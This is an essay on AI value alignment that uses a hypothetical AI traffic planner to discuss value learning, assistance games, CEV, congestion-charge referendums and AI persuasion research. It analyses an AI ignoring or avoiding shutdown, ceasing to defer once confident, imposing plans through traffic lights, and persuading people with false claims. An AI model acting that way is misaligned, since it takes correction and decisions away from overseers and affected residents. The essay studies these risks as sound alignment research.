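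Shared text can't explain all of the agreement between models' values, since models from the same period also have similar post-training, and companies copy one another's methods. Some of the shared values may still be correct. But if models got decent values from human text, as Heylighen hopes, their agreement isn't evidence that they have gone beyond their training.

### What would count as rising above training?

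Better evidence would come from models whose training gave them different biases. Suppose one company trains planning models only on texts by railway builders and rewards them for every kilometre of track. Another trains its models only on texts by landowners and rewards them for keeping property untouched. When a railway would require demolishing a poor district, the first company's small models always recommend demolition, and the second company's small models always oppose it.

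Now suppose that larger versions of both planners conclude that the city may build the railway, but only after every tenant has moved into an equally good home nearby. Neither collection of texts contains anything like this view, and both training objectives penalize it, since rehousing the tenants delays the track and the railway still destroys property. If both planners also acted on this view when it lowered their scores, shared training could hardly explain their agreement, and better moral understanding would be a serious alternative explanation.

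But the planners might agree for practical reasons. Angry tenants can block a building site, so rehousing them could be the quickest way to finish the railway and the best way to protect the landowners' other buildings. The researchers would need to include cases where the tenants can't cause trouble. They would also need to check that the planners keep the same view when the context changes, given what Trhlik and colleagues found, and when nobody seems to be watching.

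No study described here comes close to this test. It would be hard to run on the most capable models, because they train on so much text that two of them could hardly have separate sources. It would be easier to run on smaller models, but a negative result there would prove little, since the hope is about very capable systems.

In the nearest existing experiment, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly revised their own prompts across 54 runs, and researchers classified the values in the first and last versions. Three values appeared across all the models, while others depended on the model. Acknowledging uncertainty, for example, was common in the Claude models and GPT-5.1 but almost absent in GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. Rewriting one's instructions is a little like reflecting on one's goals, but the models' weights stayed the same, and all the models had probably learned from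 much of the same text. The shared values therefore don't show that models reach the same values independently, and the differences look more like traces of each company's training than like progress towards one moral view.

A preference that goes against the developer's commercial interests isn't enough to show better values either. Wang and colleagues offered models a short or a long version of the same task. The models were more inclined to choose the short version when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Customers pay for AI largely to get rid of tedious work, so no company would want to train in this preference, and the researchers doubt that any did so on purpose. The models may have picked it up from people's writing about their boring jobs, but whatever its source,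 it has nothing to do with morality.

Passing the test doesn't require any particular shared view, so planners that overcame opposite kinds of training might agree that people should keep their cars. Their agreement also wouldn't settle whether there are objective moral truths, because minds that think in similar ways might agree without being right.

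## Should an AI learn what people choose or what they would endorse on reflection?

Developers who don't trust a system to outgrow a commercial goal could try value learning instead. The company would try to give its planning system the final goal of helping the people affected get what they value, and the system would work out what they value from their journeys, purchases, votes and complaints. Training might instil a different goal, as it did in the coin experiment, but suppose for now that it works.

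The evidence about what people want often conflicts. A woman may drive to work every morning and then vote to ban cars from the city centre. A planner that learns only from her driving will tend to recommend the technology plan, which lets her keep driving. A planner that estimates what she would endorse after thinking it over might recommend the restriction plan. Both planners need a theory of how her values lead to her behaviour.

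### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning runs ordinary reinforcement learning backwards: it starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. People make mistakes, so the method usually assumes that they choose better options more often, but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula:

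$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here *c* is an option, E[*U*(*c*)] is how much the person expects to value it, and β is how reliably she picks what she expects to value more. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the option she expects to value most. Suppose a commuter expects to value driving one unit more than taking the bus. She drives on 73% of days if β is 1, and on about 95% if β is 3.

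A system that has watched her can use the formula in reverse. If she drives on 95% of days, β times the difference in value must be about 3. She could have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or have a mild preference and choose carefully, and the system can't tell which from her commuting alone.

Under the formula, no one chooses the worse of two options more than half the time. A system that relies on it must therefore conclude that a woman who usually drives instead of taking the bus prefers driving, even if she prefers the bus and drives out of habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the formula for this kind of reason. People often make systematic errors, such as overestimating small risks or fearing a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, which random noise doesn't describe.

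### A driver who votes against cars

A planner could allow for habit by comparing two explanations. Either the commuter values comfort, in which case the probability that she drives every day is 0.9, or she wants lower emissions but follows habit, in which case it is 0.6. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the planner starts with even odds and then learns that she drives every day, the probability that she values comfort becomes

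$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

It rises only a little, because both kinds of person usually drive. Then the planner learns that she voted for a car-free centre. Someone who values comfort would do this with probability 0.2, and someone who wants lower emissions with probability 0.8:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27$$

The planner now infers that she probably wants lower emissions, although she has never left the car at home. It would have inferred something different under another assumption about habit.

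| Assumed strength of habit | Chance that someone who wants lower emissions drives every day | Probability she values comfort, after the driving | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Very strong | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The planner infers that she probably values comfort if the figure is below 0.225, and that she probably wants lower emissions if it is above. Her actions give the planner no basis for choosing the figure.

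The calculation also treats "drives every day" as one fact. If the planner counted ten drives as ten separate pieces of evidence, each would multiply the odds of comfort by 1.5, bringing them to about 58 to 1. The vote would then lower the odds only to about 14 to 1. Counting the drives separately is wrong if a single habit produced all ten, but that is another assumption about habit. The planner might also be wrong to trust the vote, since the driver may have voted to please her teenage daughter.

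Sometimes a person's behaviour reveals nothing about her values. In a village with no bus, people drive whether they value comfort or the climate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if an action is best under two possible goals, an assistant that sees a person take it can't become certain which goal she has.

If the planner asks people what they want, it may learn less than it would from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people communicated their preferences to an AI better through choices than by writing a prompt. As few as two choices predicted as much as the prompt did, mostly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. They often didn't realise this and picked the less accurate method.

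That is a good reason to learn from choices if the aim is to predict what people want in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that they would endorse those choices on reflection. A system could correctly predict that a smoker will buy cigarettes tomorrow, even though he might wish he wouldn't.

### Why more data does not separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a planner can't determine how strong the commuter's habit is from data about behaviour, however much it has.

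They split a person into two parts. Her reward function *R* is what she wants. Her planner *p* (a part of her mind here, not the company's system) is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases. Together they produce her behaviour, π:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only π, and for any *R*, some *p* makes the equation true. At least three odd explanations fit any behaviour perfectly. She might want nothing and just happen to act this way. She might want exactly what she does at every moment and always get it. Or she might hate everything she does and always fail to avoid it.

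Scientists usually reject strange explanations like these because simpler ones are available. But if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, the strange ones are among the simplest, because they contain little beyond the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes.

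Simplicity can't even exclude the exact opposite of the sensible explanation. If −*p* is a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

so reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. By this standard, a mother who loves her children is about as simple as one who hates them and has bungled every attempt to harm them for twenty years.

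The result holds even for a system that knows what a person would do in every possible situation. But it depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for reasonable languages, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

A value learner therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation can't supply. People clearly share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. A language model could learn many of them from text in which people express regret about their habits. But developers would still have to decide to treat those regrets as true and the habits as mistakes. A man who writes that he ought to drive less may just be repeating what his friends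 say.

Developers also cannot look up the right assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a complete account of this relationship would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

### Assistance games

A system that had inferred someone's values perfectly would still need to know what to do with them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from a person's morning behaviour that she wants coffee. The robot should want her to get coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

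The group, which includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, therefore describes the problem as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person values. Only she knows what that is, so both do better when she teaches the robot and it learns from her.

To teach a robot her preferences, a person may have to choose differently than she would alone. In one example, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Alone, she would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each,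 which is worth only 0.04 less than two paperclips, provided the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent.

Similarly, a resident who knew the planner was watching might take the bus for a week to make a point. A planner that mistook this for her normal commute would misjudge her.

In rating-based training, a system can score well by giving answers that only look good. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games remove this incentive to deceive, because the system's success depends on what the person really wants. The paper also shows that computers can solve complex assistance games, which many researchers had considered impractical. But the system still needs a model of how people respond to it, and the models in earlier work could differ greatly from how real people behave. A planner with a poor model might try to help residents and still misjudge what they want.

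The uncertainty in these games also gives the system a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot has an action in mind and can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the planning system is considering closing a road. It thinks the closure is worth 10 to the residents with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. If it waits, the residents decide, and they make the wrong decision with probability *e*. The expected values are

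$$\text{close the road now: } 20p - 10 \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 10p - 10e$$

With *p* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.1, closing the road now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, so the planner waits. The residents' decision is useful information about whether the closure is good for them, so the planner doesn't need a rule to respect them.

If *p* rises to 0.95 and the residents are no worse at judging, closing the road now is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5. In general, as long as the closure looks more likely to be good than bad, waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the planner defers only if it thinks the residents are less likely to be wrong than it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the general point that a robot has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

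These conditions tend to occur together. A planner that attributes the commuter's driving to habit already believes that she often acts against her own values. If she then objects to the road closure, the planner can attribute her objection to habit too.

### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known proposal for going beyond people's actual choices. Under CEV, a superintelligence would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were (Yudkowsky, 2004).

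In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he decided this because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

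He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation, as with the diamond. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. For the commuter, learning that a new bus is quicker than her car is a short distance. Coming to care as much about people in 2300 as about her neighbours would be a considerably longer one.

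For humanity as a whole, the system would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where they agreed. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but might never agree on the best pizza topping. On reflection, nearly everyone might likewise want a stable climate and still disagree about rationing beef.

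Yudkowsky suggested that the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, the system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying it. This rule doesn't settle the choice between the climate plans, because rationing both prevents a harm and directs how people live. Later in the essay, he doubted whether the rule belonged in the system's starting procedure, where it could make the programmers' mistakes harder to correct.

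### Does reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Philosophers have long discussed related views, on which a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. All such views raise the question of which version counts. Suppose the commuter spends a year with families who have lost their homes to floods, then a year with carers who couldn't reach their patients without a car. She might end up with different views if the two years came in the opposite order, even though she would know the same facts and have thought for the same time.

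Yudkowsky saw that the extrapolation might not converge. If people's wishes were too chaotic, he wanted the system to call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. If humanity hadn't decided something yet, he wanted the system to leave the options open.

Others doubt that reflection has an endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) works with many people and organisations that pursue different goals, without assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent result. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) questions whether a hypothetical, idealised state reflects our values more truly than our present, messy preferences do. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that a person can't forever try to approximate an ideal self and must create herself. On his view, the commuter's volition about cars may not exist until she makes up her mind.

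Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a partial solution, because people sometimes change their minds when they learn something new. If the commuter drives only because she thinks the bus takes an hour, and it now takes twenty minutes, a system can reasonably use what she would want if she knew. But people's preferences also change without their becoming better informed. Someone who moves to a car-free street may come to love it, and someone who moves to a suburb may come to love driving. People can also adapt to addictive or oppressive conditions. A system that aimed at these later preferences would have to decide which changes were legitimate, and there is no agreed way to do that.

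Somebody also has to choose the procedure for working out what people would endorse. Yudkowsky admits that even leaving everything to humanity is a decision the programmers make, and that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different results. The programmers must choose whose wishes to extrapolate, how far to extrapolate them, and what the imagined people learn in the process. A company that wanted to sell ration trackers could have its system imagine residents who had studied every emissions table but had never met the man who needs a lift to hospital, and it could describe the result as the residents' considered view without lying.

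One safeguard Yudkowsky considers is a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He is uneasy about it because Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of what they saw if shown the year 2000, including things we now consider moral progress. A judge who vetoed whatever shocked him could block real improvements, but the safeguard only works if he takes his shock into account.

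People can also reflect for themselves, without a machine predicting the result. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help users clarify what they value before a system learns their preferences. This only reaches conclusions close to the user's current views, but she can notice one she doesn't accept. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a different risk that this approach carries. People form their preferences partly through interaction, so a system could satisfy someone's stated preferences perfectly because it had shaped them. If the commuter wants a car-free centre after ten conversations with the planner, we need to know what the planner said to judge whether it shaped that preference.

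### When a system stops listening to objections

Yudkowsky thinks that between people, a considered objection should usually be final. If someone has heard a politician's argument and still disagrees, the politician can't claim to be following that person's volition. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a person's present decision carries some weight, but the system may override it if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. He also guesses that the system would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies.

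Yudkowsky pictured coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) setting a few universal rules rather than running people's lives. But an AI planner built on the same principles could close a road without giving residents a veto or an explanation.

This might be acceptable if the planner knew what people would endorse. But in the off-switch calculation, confidence alone was enough to make the planner stop deferring, and a mistaken planner can be as confident as a correct one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this could happen even in a system that is uncertain about human values, as the theory recommends.

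In his example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it.

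This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The best possible result is 2, so the person expects to lose no matter what instructions she gives. An off switch that the system can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty system assigns no value to obeying it. If the designers hard-code the system to shut down on command, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the system down if it disobeys. But if the system can find a way to avoid the point where she could press the switch, it has a reason to do so.

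A planner could have the same kind of fault if someone entered a survey scale backwards, so that "strongly object" counted as strong approval. It might be properly uncertain about every resident's opinion and still become more confident with each complaint that it should close the road. The earlier proofs that value learners accept useful correction assume that the system draws correct conclusions from its evidence. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed.

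Yudkowsky's organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has raised a further problem called fully updated deference. Suppose the planner can also watch the residents until it knows what they want, then act without asking. In the first off-switch example, where *p* was 0.6 and *e* was 0.1, waiting for the residents' decision was worth 5. If watching has no drawbacks and teaches the planner everything, it will go ahead with the closure exactly when the closure is good, which is worth 6. It therefore prefers to learn from the residents and then stop deferring to them. If it foresees this, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning.

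Researchers who favour assistance games reasonably reply that a system that has correctly learned what people want will do it, so people lose little if they can't switch it off. The disagreement is about what happens when the system has learned as much as it can and is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and will try to learn more about it, but it has no uncertainty about whether people want paperclips, so nothing it learns about colours will stop it.

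*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar criticism of assistance games in general. They treat a person's utility function as unknown but assume that some utility function correctly describes her values. If the commuter thinks that no amount of clean air could compensate for the government recording her journeys, a planner that can only trade one against the other will misrepresent her values however long it observes her.

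Some proposals limit what a system may do, no matter how confident it is. Carey suggests looking for designs in which only one small, carefully checked part has to work for the system to obey a shutdown command. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, would impose fixed requirements such as honesty and obeying the law. A system following CEV might tell a kind lie if it concluded that idealised people would approve, but the paper's honesty requirement would forbid it.

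Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences, even informed ones, are the wrong target for a system that works across many parts of life. They think it should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. They accept simpler preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade cost against quality. An AI used for public planning might have to report people's objections separately from its forecast of how they would feel later, and leave the decision to elected officials. But if the people negotiating the standards prefer a planner that avoids uncomfortable proposals, it may never mention options such as rationing.

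### An uncomfortable plan from a system that works as intended

Suppose the company trains its planner on what residents say two years after a city adopts a plan, when they have had time to live with it and think it over. Plans score highly if most residents are glad the city went ahead. In the training data, people often objected strongly to road closures beforehand and approved of them later, so the planner learns that early objections predict very little about later opinion. When a town asks how to cut emissions, the planner recommends closing the high street even though residents are furious about the idea.

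The company wanted the planner to recommend what residents would later endorse, and it is doing so. Some people hope for this kind of uncomfortable advice from an AI that has overcome its training, but the planner gave it without correcting a bias, replacing its goals, or acquiring an unintended one.

If most people in the town would be glad in two years, that is a serious reason to close the street. But the survey reached only people who still lived there. The shopkeeper whose customers came by car had closed his business and moved away, so he wasn't surveyed. Some of those who stayed may have come to like the quiet, while others may just have got used to a longer walk.

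The timing of the company's survey also mattered. If it had surveyed residents a week after each closure, while they were still getting lost on the diversions, the same method would probably have produced a planner that left the high street open.

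## Would people accept disruptive solutions from an AI, and who should decide?

Support for a real policy, Stockholm's congestion charge, depended just as much on when people were surveyed. From January 2006, drivers paid one or two euros each time they drove into or out of the inner city during the day on weekdays. The mayor had promised before the election that there would be no road tolls, but the small Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, Eliasson (2014) compared six surveys, each answered by between 1,600 and 3,040 residents, that asked how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

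| Survey | Stage | In favour, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the start | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge made permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | | 67% |
| 2011 | | 68% |

The trial lasted seven months, and in a referendum that September 53% voted to keep the charge. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* points out that Edinburgh held its vote before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected the charge.

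Support for the charge in Stockholm doesn't seem to have risen because people saw it work. Traffic across the line fell by about a fifth, and queues shrank by much more, but Eliasson found that beliefs about the charge's effects had hardly changed. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who said the charge had no effect. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15% to 53%. Judging by their survey answers, the people who cut their car trips were unaware of about three quarters of the drop.

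They also forgot what they used to think. The share intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points between 2005 and 2006, but in 2007 only 13% of people remembered becoming more positive over that time.

Eliasson discusses several other explanations. The disasters people had feared didn't happen, and the public may have come to see the charge as an environmental measure rather than a tax. People may also have a status quo bias, a preference for the way things are now.

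### Where opposition lasted

Gothenburg, a much smaller city than Stockholm, introduced its own congestion charge in January 2013. Support had fallen to 27% just before the charge began and then rose, as in Stockholm. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2014) surveyed residents by post before and after the change to try to separate the possible causes. According to Börjesson, in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, that research attributed the shift to status quo bias.

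In September 2014, 57% of Gothenburg's voters chose to abolish the congestion charge, according to Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge Gothenburg* (Börjesson gives 55%). The vote wasn't binding. The parties looked for alternatives and concluded that other measures could meet the city's traffic and environmental targets, but that only the charge could pay for a planned rail tunnel, so the council kept it. Support fell after the charge went up in January 2015 and was still falling when Börjesson wrote in 2018.

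She gives several possible reasons. Gothenburg had less congestion to begin with, so drivers gained less. At peak times, only about a quarter of trips across the charging line were by public transport, compared with three quarters in Stockholm, and many commuters on low incomes depended on their cars. Most residents lost more from the charge than they gained. The tunnel's estimated benefits were less than half its cost, and most of them went to commuters from other towns. Employees with company cars paid no tax when their employers covered the charge, and three quarters of these drivers were in the top three of eleven income groups.

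Support in Stockholm also dropped, to 60%, after the city raised the peak charge by 75% in 2016 and extended it to a bypass.

The restriction plan would probably meet both reactions. People in a city centre with good trains might complain for a year and then oppose any attempt to abolish their driving rations. In the village with no bus, living with the ration would confirm people's fears.

### Do people trust moral advice from an AI?

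Neither Swedish city got its plan from an AI, and people may judge the same proposal differently when an AI makes it. In several experiments, people liked an AI's moral advice as long as they didn't know where it came from. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

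Good writing may explain part of this. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

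In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas from after the model's release, so that it couldn't have read his answers. Their pilot study had 187 participants, including business students and a panel of academics and clergy, who chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time when they didn't know the source.

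The main experiment, with 642 people, varied what they knew.

| What participants saw | Participants | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 219 | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with sources named | 211 | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, with sources hidden | 212 | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice greatly reduces people's aversion to AI. But the first two rows aren't quite comparable, because the first group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the second said which of two answers was more useful. Someone can find a chatbot's answer useful and still want to talk to a person. The second and third groups answered the same question, so the gap between them is better evidence. The share who chose the AI's answer was about seven points lower when the source was named.

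Trust also depends on the advice itself. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran four studies with about 2,600 participants in total. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when their advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the best total outcome even if somebody had to be sacrificed. They expected AI advisers to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI in future more than they would with a human.

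People would therefore likely distrust both the advice and the adviser if an AI planner defended rationing by adding up benefits. All these experiments also asked people to judge advice about someone else's problem. People may be much less tolerant of a machine's advice when they have to make the sacrifice themselves, such as giving up their car.

### The reversal test

If people come to like a measure soon after it starts, perhaps their objections were never about its merits. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If people think increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask them whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming the present level is about as good as it can get, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

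Suppose the restriction plan would cut driving by a third, and a resident says this would make life worse. She also doesn't think a third more driving would make life better, because the roads are bad enough already. So she thinks the present amount is about right. But that amount resulted from decades of decisions about fuel tax, ring roads and where to put housing estates. Hardly any of the people who made those decisions were trying to find the best amount of driving, so it would be a coincidence if they had found it.

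Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. Suppose cheap fuel is about to raise a city's traffic by a fifth, and the city introduces a charge just high enough to keep traffic where it is. Years later fuel becomes expensive again, and traffic will fall a fifth below today's level if the charge stays. If residents would rather keep the charge than abolish it and return to today's level, they seem to prefer the charge with less traffic to what they have now, which is a reason to introduce it now.

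Stockholm comes close to a real example, since most residents opposed the charge beforehand and then chose to keep it. But a bias towards the status quo can also inflate support for a policy once it is in place. Eliasson mentions loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In an invented example, the charge costs a driver £2 a day and saves her time worth £1.50 to her, and she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. Before the charge starts, she compares a loss that feels like £4 with a gain of £1.50, and votes against it. A year later, abolishing it would give her back £2 but take away the time she saves, a loss that feels like £3, so she votes to keep it.

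In general, if the charge is *c*, the time saved is worth *t*, and losses weigh λ times as much as gains, she opposes both introducing and abolishing the charge whenever

$$\frac{c}{\lambda} < t < \lambda c$$

With a £2 charge and λ at 2, this covers everyone whose time saving is worth between £1 and £4. Some of them gain from the charge and others lose. The driver in the example supports the charge, although it leaves her 50p a day worse off unless the city spends the money on something she values. A planner trained on what residents say two years later would learn to recommend such charges.

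The test also gives people a fair chance to defend the status quo. One good defence is that change can hurt people who planned around present conditions. A couple may have bought a house twenty miles from work because driving was cheap, and any large change they hadn't planned for, in either direction, would leave them worse off. People may also have relied on a promise. Stockholm's voters could reasonably be angry that their mayor broke her promise to them, even if they came to like the charge. These are reasons to phase in a plan or compensate people, but they don't show that today's level of driving is best in the long run.

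Objections based on rights mostly pass the test. If a man objects to the government recording his journeys, we can ask whether he would also object to it recording fewer than it does today. He would probably welcome that, so he isn't objecting out of a preference for the status quo.

### Who pays and who has a say

Even if a plan is good on the whole and people dislike it purely out of habit, that doesn't entitle anyone to carry it out without asking them. A surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's consent. A city could do almost nothing if every resident had a veto, so public policy has to rely on voting instead of individual consent.

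It is often unclear who should vote. The Stockholm charge applied within the city's borders, so only the city's referendum counted. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and counting these as well, a majority opposed the charge. Eliasson warns that this combined total is skewed too, because only municipalities with hostile majorities held such votes, and that residents inside the line paid more on average than those outside. Many of the people with most at stake in the restriction plan will live in other countries or haven't been born yet, and they have no vote in any referendum on it.

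The timing of the vote also matters. Börjesson recommends a trial followed by a referendum, and advises cities not to hold a referendum just before a charge starts, because support dips then. This is sensible advice for a city that wants people to vote from experience, but it would also suit a city that had already decided on the charge and wanted a yes vote. A trial is fairer if the council says in advance what would count as failure and makes the trial easy to end. Some measures, such as demolishing a bus depot, can't have a trial because the council can't reverse them.

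Another difficulty is that an AI's advice reflects the judgement of whoever trained it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors on ethics from a professional ethicist's answers. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it predicted what its own trainer would say, although ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. Modern language models learn from far more people, but developers still choose which answers to reward. When the planning system labels a ration fair, a government can't rule out that this reflects only the views of the company's raters, or views that help sell ration trackers.

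### Recommending, persuading and imposing

How much this matters depends on what the system does with its conclusion. It could recommend the restriction plan by describing it and the alternatives, saying who would lose under each, and leaving the decision to the government. It could try to persuade people, choosing what to tell them based on what will win them over. Or it could impose the plan without permission, for instance by using its control of a city's traffic lights to keep cars waiting until drivers give up.

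*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a view that AI moral advisers should help people examine a dilemma and reason for themselves, not act as authorities. This role is close to recommending, but the boundary between recommending and deciding is not sharp. An AI planner has nearly made the decision itself if it shows a minister only one workable plan, or if an overworked council approves its recommendations without reading them.

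Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reason to worry about AI persuasion, even though persuasion, unlike imposing a solution, lets people make up their own minds. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much agreement changed compared with a chat about something unrelated.

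| Human persuaders | Change they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

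In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People also couldn't tell when they were getting more falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

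So a town's agreement to close its high street after talking to the planner would be poor evidence that closing it was right. The researchers assigned the AI its side of the argument, and it was still persuasive. A planner working for a company that sells ration trackers could argue just as persuasively for rationing, and one working for an oil company could do so for roads. Hackenburg and colleagues do think a persuasive AI could leave people better informed than human campaigns do, if its claims are accurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

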